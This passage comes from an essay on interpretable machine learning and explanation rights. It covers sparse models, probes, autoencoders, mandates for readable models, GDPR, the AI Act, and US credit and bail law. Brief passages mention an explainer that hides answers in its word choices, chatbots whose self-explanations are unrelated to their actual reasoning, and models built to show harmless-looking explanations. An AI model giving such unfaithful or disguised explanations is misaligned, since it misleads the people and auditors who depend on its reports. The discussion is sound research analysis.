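Another approach tries to make the layers easier to trace. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For simple tasks with computer code, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate the few units and connections involved and draw them as a diagram.

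Sparse models address the part of the calculation that a concept layer leaves uninterpreted, although people still have to work out what each unit does. They need far more computation than ordinary models to reach the same ability. Diagrams of these models also describe narrow tasks, so someone who understood how a model closes quotation marks would still not know how it answers a medical question.

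### Training a model so that people can test its explanations

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues criticise both sides of the debate. They write that new post hoc methods keep appearing and then failing tests, and that nobody can tell when one is faithful. They complain that many interpretable models come with unsupported claims, perform poorly or suit only a few tasks. They add that most companies lack the staff to design such models and start from a ready-made network. They describe company practice fairly, but they are too harsh about performance on tabular data with meaningful features, where simple models often do as well as complex ones.

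They describe three alternatives, all of which use flexible networks but train them with explanation in mind.

The most practical approach makes faithfulness easy to measure. A common test deletes the words that an explanation calls important and checks whether the prediction changes. This can mislead with an ordinary model, which wasn't trained on text with missing words and may react to the gaps themselves. Deleting random words during training fixes this by teaching the model to handle incomplete text. Suppose such a model gives a job application a score of 0.70, and the score rises to 0.85 when an auditor masks "Woman's" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club". The auditor then has good evidence that the word lowered the score. She can also search for the set of words whose removal changes the prediction most, which gives her both an explanation and a measure of its quality. Researchers have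 done this with general-purpose models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2.

A second alternative is to train the model so that a chosen type of explanation is faithful. In one version, an explainer selects a few words and the model predicts from those words alone. However, the explainer may learn to encode the answer in its choice of words. It could keep "the" for every positive film review and "a" for every negative one, and the model would predict perfectly from words that explain nothing. Training the explainer and the model separately prevents this particular problem.

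The last option is for a model to explain itself in words, as chatbots readily do. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues consider this dangerous at present. Developers train these models on explanations that people find convincing, written by people who don't know how the models work. A chatbot can therefore give a sensible reason unrelated to how it reached its answer.

The proposal to make faithfulness measurable is the most convincing of the three, because it replaces a claim about a model's design with a test that an auditor can run. Steerling-8B's mask token applies the same idea from the start of training, and Andreas Madsen worked on both projects. But a measurable model is still a black box, since the auditor learns that the word "Woman's" lowered the score but not how the model combines that word with the rest of the application.

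### Looking inside a trained network

Many researchers study the internal states of existing language models. This is also post hoc explanation, but unlike LIME or a surrogate model, it draws on the model's calculation as well as its inputs and outputs. Rudin's criticisms apply more strongly to some of these methods than to others.

Her complaint about wrong reasons applies fully to probes. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the internal state contains that information, but the network may not use it. In the earlier example of a model $f=x_1$, a probe given the value of $x_1$ could account for 64% of the variation in the correlated feature $x_2$, which the model ignores. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite experiments in which probes did as well on untrained networks as on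 trained ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's internal states as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues cite later work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs has an interest in this criticism because it offers an alternative, but anyone can repeat the experiments.

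Changing a feature and watching the output gives stronger evidence than a surrogate can, because it tests the model itself. It shows that the feature can affect the output, though a large change may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. It also doesn't show that the feature's name covers everything the feature represents, so leakage is as much a problem for features that researchers find after training as for concepts that designers build in.

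Rudin's argument that a fully faithful explanation would replace the model is weak here, because an account of one mechanism can be true without replacing the model, even though a complete account of a language model's internals would be as long as the model. Her complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer, since researchers who have correctly traced one mechanism may know nothing about the one that matters in a particular case. An autoencoder is also a second model that may need troubleshooting. All of these methods require access to the model's internal states, which people affected by a company's secret model do not have.

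A language model that drafts a letter probably needs no explanation under the limits that Rudin and her group set on her argument, because its user can read and correct the letter. This reasoning does not extend to a model that ranks job applicants.

An employer could still use a language model for part of that job. The model could fill in a table of each applicant's qualifications and years of experience, and a short scorecard could then rank the applicants. This is a concept bottleneck whose concepts the applicants can check. If the scorecard accepts only whole years and yes-or-no answers, the entries can carry little of the extra information that decimals could encode. An applicant who finds a wrong entry can have it corrected without knowing how the language model processed her application.

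## Mandating interpretable models

A court or bank that wants a readable model can already buy or build one. Rudin doubts that enough of them will, because companies earn more from models that nobody can copy, and she sees no way around this obstacle except policy. She puts forward two possible mandates:

1. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists.
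2. Anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are.

The second is weaker because it leaves the buyer free to choose the black box, but she thinks it might have a similar effect. Sellers would have to try interpretable methods, and a careless attempt would invite criticism. Buyers could see how much accuracy they gain by giving up a readable model.

In 2024 Rudin and colleagues wrote that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions when a model is 100% accurate, when nobody needs a reason, and when there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. Their example of 100% accuracy is finding lesions in medical images. This is a poor example because the AI in the experiment with radiologists described earlier was wrong about roughly five of the 50 chest X-rays.

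### Who profits from secrecy

The rule list for predicting arrests is about as accurate as COMPAS, but no company could charge courts for three rules that anyone can copy. Secrecy and complexity can therefore be profitable even when they add no accuracy. The seller also loses nothing when mistakes harm other people. For example, a prisoner may serve extra years because somebody mistyped an answer on the company's long form. Rudin sees some of the same problems in the credit rating agencies that contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

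Another of her examples is BreezoMeter, a company whose air-quality model Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model was secret, outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. The complaint about secrecy is fair, but the example doesn't show that an interpretable model would have rated the air correctly.

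If the problem is that sellers don't pay for mistakes, lawmakers could make them liable. A company that owed damages for every miscalculated score would have a reason to shorten its questionnaire. But a person claiming damages would have to prove that the error changed her score. Glenn Rodríguez could not prove this about his COMPAS score without the formula, so liability would work poorly for secret models.

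Sellers also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that if people can game a score, it is probably badly designed, since whatever raises a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. This is convincing for paying debts on time, but less so for features that merely correlate with good behaviour, such as applying for a loan in the morning, which would stop predicting repayment once applicants knew about it. A designer can leave such features out, but the model may then lose some accuracy.

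She suggests paying developers a lump sum in place of licence income and releasing the model to the public. She expects this to appeal to academics and charitable foundations. A single payment would not cover retesting the model as the population changes, so that would need separate funding.

She concedes that the stronger mandate would not solve every problem, and that applying it too broadly might keep companies out of fields where machine learning could benefit society. She mainly wants it to stop companies from selling secret models for predicting recidivism, and possibly for credit scoring, where people can build accurate, readable models.

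### Putting the stronger rule into practice

Anyone can prove that an equally accurate interpretable model exists by producing one, but it is close to impossible to prove that none exists, because a failed search may only mean that the searcher gave up too early. Even CORELS's proof covers only rule lists. A workable law would therefore have to depend on whether somebody had searched properly.

Rudin puts this burden on the seller, who has the data and the staff but would profit from failing to find an accurate interpretable model. For example, a seller could compare its black box with a tree grown by the old CART algorithm and report a large gap in accuracy. Rudin and colleagues cite experiments in which CART rarely found a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different samples of the data. They recommend starting with a modern algorithm for sparse additive models and then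 trying others, such as optimised trees and scoring systems. A regulator could require sellers to try a list of such methods, but would have to update the list every few years.

Outsiders have a better motive to search for an interpretable model, but they need data. Rudin's team could match the black boxes in the FICO challenge because FICO had released the credit records, and researchers could test COMPAS because ProPublica had obtained and published the Florida records. A hospital can't publish its patients' files as freely. A regulator could instead hold a set of test cases, let anyone submit an interpretable model, and run both that model and the seller's black box on them. Challengers would still need other records to train on, and the seller may use features that nobody else collects.

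The test should also use cases from the place where the model will be used, since two models that perform equally well in Florida may perform differently in Idaho. A small county may have only a few hundred such cases, too few to detect a modest difference between the models.

Lawmakers would also have to define "the same level of performance". On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found that boosted trees were right slightly more often (72.3% against 72.0%) than a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features. But the boosted trees had the lower AUC (0.789 against 0.795), so which model is better depends on the measure. Both differences are far smaller than the variation between test sets, so a regulator could reasonably call the two models equal.

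Larger gaps would cause more disputes. Suppose a black box is right one percentage point more often than a scorecard in a test of $n$ people, and exactly one of the two models is right for 10% of them. The standard error of the gap is then about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$. A law could count the models as equal unless the black box is clearly better, or only if the black box's lead is clearly below some margin, such as two points.

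| Test cases | 95% interval for the black box's lead | Equal unless the lead is clearly above zero | Equal only if the lead is clearly below two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.0 to 3.0 points | Black box barred | Black box allowed |
| 10,000 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | Black box allowed | Black box barred |

The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions from the same results, and both conclusions reverse when the test gets larger. The seller has a reason to run a large test under the first definition, and the challenger does under the second. The right size for the margin also can't be settled by statistics. A lead of one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 fewer mistakes in 100,000 loan decisions, and lawmakers would have to decide whether giving every applicant readable reasons matters more than avoiding those mistakes.

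Models also improve. If the seller released a version three points better than the scorecard, the rule would no longer bar it, and a court that had switched to the scorecard could switch back. A better scorecard a year later might make the black box unlawful again. Each switch costs money and changes which defendants go to jail. Fixed review dates, perhaps every three years, would make switches less frequent but sometimes leave the worse model in use.

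Someone would also have to decide which models count as interpretable. Rudin wants a broad definition that each field can adapt. A seller could exploit that breadth by adding a layer of named concepts to what is otherwise a black box. If the COMPAS formula is as simple as Rudin believes, the company that sells it could comply with the rule by publishing the formula.

The weaker mandate avoids most of these difficulties, because nobody has to decide whether two models are equal. But the report goes to the buyer, who is usually not the person the model scores. If a lender learns that its black box is right 74% of the time and a scorecard 73%, it may prefer the extra percentage point to giving applicants reasons they can check.

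### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2019 Rudin found it unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

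The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secret protection meant it did not have to tell her more.

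The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A surrogate that reached the same result from other features would presumably fail this test, because it doesn't describe what the company did. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough either, because neither is concise and easy to understand. A company must still give an explanation even if its model is complicated.

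An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted the woman to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and about a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require this, but suggested that the Austrian court might find it enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a company could satisfy the GDPR with a post hoc method. As in Sullivan's loan example, such an explanation can be true and still leave out the main reason for the decision.

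The Court was stricter about trade secrets, requiring a company that wants to protect information to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. EU law therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The disclosure requirement allows someone outside the company to compare the explanation with the actual calculation.

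Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act has no such limit. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for hiring and credit scoring. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation, which must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

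Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post hoc methods in their current form would be appropriate under Article 86, because these methods reveal so little about a complex model. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, while their theorems concern whether a reader can infer how the model treats other people. An employer could explain how a score contributed to rejecting an applicant without making the model's other decisions predictable. Their doubt is stronger if "main elements" includes the reasons for the score, which courts have not yet decided.

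Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them. This exemption doesn't cover systems that public authorities use, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the law firm Kennedys' account of the proposal, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. If Rudin's stronger mandate had similar terms, private lenders could keep the black boxes they already use, but COMPAS would get only a few extra years, because courts use it.

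It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was delayed too. Kennedys describes the proposed delay as applying to Chapter III of the Act, while the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also warns against assuming a blanket postponement. On this reading, people have had the right since August 2026. However, the rules that define high-risk systems are in Chapter III, so a company could argue that Article 86 applies to nothing before December 2027.

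### American rules on credit and bail

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require American lenders that refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to black box models in circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders could not use their lack of understanding of their own models as a defense.

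In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB pointed out that post hoc explanations approximate models and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's argument about trust, but it still allows post hoc explanations that the lender can check.

The circular also quotes the official interpretations of Regulation B, under which the reasons must relate only to factors that the lender scored. So the lender in an earlier example, whose model used only income, could not tell applicants that it had refused them for living south of the river. But a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can give "age of automobile" as the reason even if the applicant does not see how her car's age relates to her creditworthiness.

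The bureau withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025, in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), published in the Federal Register (2025). It gave only general reasons. It said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It described the withdrawals as not necessarily final. The withdrawals removed the bureau's statement about black boxes but did not change the Act or Regulation B, which impose the duty to give specific reasons.

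Idaho took a different approach by requiring transparency in the risk assessment tools that courts use before trial. According to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, it was the first state to pass a law specifically promoting transparency in these tools, and the law took effect on 1 July 2019. Under the 2026 text of the Idaho Code, the public can inspect, audit and test the documents and data behind a tool. A party to a criminal case can review all the calculations and data used for the defendant's own score. EPIC reports that the law also rules out a defence based on trade secrets.

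As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) would have required the state to validate a tool as free of bias before using it. The transparency rules that became law do not include this condition.

Idaho's law requires models to be open to inspection, but not simple enough to understand. A network with ten million weights could comply if its owner opened it to inspection, although no defendant could follow the calculation. Openness is enough to let a defendant follow a formula that is simple but secret. The law would not have helped Rodríguez, because it covers decisions before trial and he was seeking parole.

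None of these laws requires an interpretable model. The table shows how Rudin's mandates and the laws would apply to three kinds of model, assuming that each law covers the decision.

| Rule | Complicated, with accurate reasons, but a readable model is as accurate | Complicated, without accurate reasons, and no readable model is as accurate | Simple but secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's stronger mandate | Barred | Allowed | Barred until published |
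| Rudin's weaker mandate | Allowed with a report | Allowed with a report | Allowed with a report |
| GDPR | Allowed with an explanation | Depends on whether a counterfactual is enough | Allowed with an explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Allowed with an explanation | Depends on what counts as a main element | Allowed with an explanation |
| US credit rules, as the CFPB read them in 2022 | Allowed with reasons | Barred | Allowed with reasons |
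| Idaho's pretrial law | Allowed if open | Allowed if open | Barred until open |

The CFPB's reading and Rudin's stronger mandate lead to opposite results in the first two cases. The bureau asked whether the lender could give accurate reasons, while Rudin asks whether it could have used an interpretable model instead. If her mandate were the only rule, a lender whose black box was the best model available could refuse applicants without being able to tell them why.

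### Validated reliability

Some philosophers would have regulators require evidence that a model works, but not an explanation of how it works. In 2019 Alex John London argued that doctors often use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. He thought that insisting on explainable models even when they are less accurate could harm patients, and that validating a system for a particular use matters more. In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that people can be justified in trusting a black box if it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can include validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of past success. They added that trusting an output does not settle whether a doctor should act on it.

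London's argument largely doesn't apply to Rudin's stronger mandate. He objects to giving up accuracy for an explanation, but her mandate rules out a black box only when an interpretable model is just as accurate.

The comparison with medicines also works less well for courts. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo, and compare the outcomes. If a judge detains a man because of his risk score, nobody can find out whether he would have committed an offence if released, so the data lack some of the cases that would reveal false alarms. Showing that a risk score is accurate on average also does little to help a person whose own form contains an error.

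A regulator can demand validation as well as openness, as Idaho's courts now do. The Idaho Supreme Court found in *In Re* (2024), an order on approving pretrial tools, that the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment had been validated nationally. Since January 2025, Idaho courts have been allowed to consider only approved tools. Both tools add up points for a small number of facts about the defendant, so a lawyer can check the result by hand.

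### Justifiability

In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu praise interpretable models where people can build them, but think this is difficult for text and images. For other cases, they argue that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and justifiable. A model is justifiable, roughly, if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Babic and Cohen had also helped write the 2021 article in which post hoc explanations were criticized for giving "ersatz understanding".

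They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which make the act right. An explanation of a decision should give the motivating reason, which post hoc methods are meant to provide but don't, while a justification needs only the normative reason. For example, if a black box allocates donated organs, they think one of the most relevant questions is whether the distribution is fair, and an account of the network's calculations would not answer it.

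They compare this to an appeal. An American appeals court checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made legal errors. It doesn't try to discover what actually moved the judge. The comparison supports their view that a decision can be justified without a psychological account of how someone reached it. But an appeals court has a written record and stated reasons to review, which a score alone doesn't provide.

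In another example from Babic and colleagues, a simple, open formula for allocating organs is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who read the formula would trust it less, which shows that understanding does not guarantee trust. But patients could object to the penalty only because they could read the formula. In a black box, the penalty might go unnoticed, since few patients drive such cars and the overall distribution would still look fair.

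Justifiability could still work alongside other rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats a person's right to check her own data as separate from her right to an explanation. A defendant with access to her data could find a wrong entry in her record even if the model remained a black box, though she could not tell whether the entry had affected her score. Justifiability is also not yet detailed enough for a regulator to write into a rule, because Babic and colleagues leave open what kinds of reason an organisation should give and how to balance competing moral theories.

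### Explanations between opponents

In 2022 Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that post hoc explanations fail when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. For example, a lender explaining a refusal may want an explanation that discourages a complaint, whereas an engineer looking for faults in her own model wants an accurate one. Because there is no agreed correct explanation for a complex model, the lender can choose the method, its settings and the comparison data, and the applicant can't show that the choice was wrong.

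A lender can do this without reporting any false numbers. Suppose its risk score adds two points for each missed payment and five for living in a certain district. An applicant from that district has missed two payments. Her interventional Shapley value for each feature is the feature's weight times the difference between her value and the average, so it depends on whom the lender includes in the average.

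| Comparison group | Average missed payments | Share living in the district | Value for missed payments | Value for the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 20% | 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3 | 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4 |
| Applicants from the district | 1 | 100% | 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 | 5 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

Both rows are correct, but the second leaves out the largest reason for her high score. She could object only if she knew which group the lender used and why. A lender can also manipulate the model itself. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that developers can build models that always come with harmless-looking explanations, and other work showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

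A regulator could prescribe the method and the comparison group, which would stop this trick but not a model designed around the prescribed method. Giving an independent examiner access to the model would be safer. She could change the applicant's district, run the model again and see the score fall by five points, without needing the lender's explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes this possible in Europe to a limited extent, because a court or authority can demand the protected information once somebody has brought a case.

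With an interpretable model, a lender could also pick, from several equally accurate scorecards, the one whose reasons sound least objectionable. But the lender has to choose before it knows who will complain, and once it has published the scorecard, every applicant can see the five points it assigns for the district.
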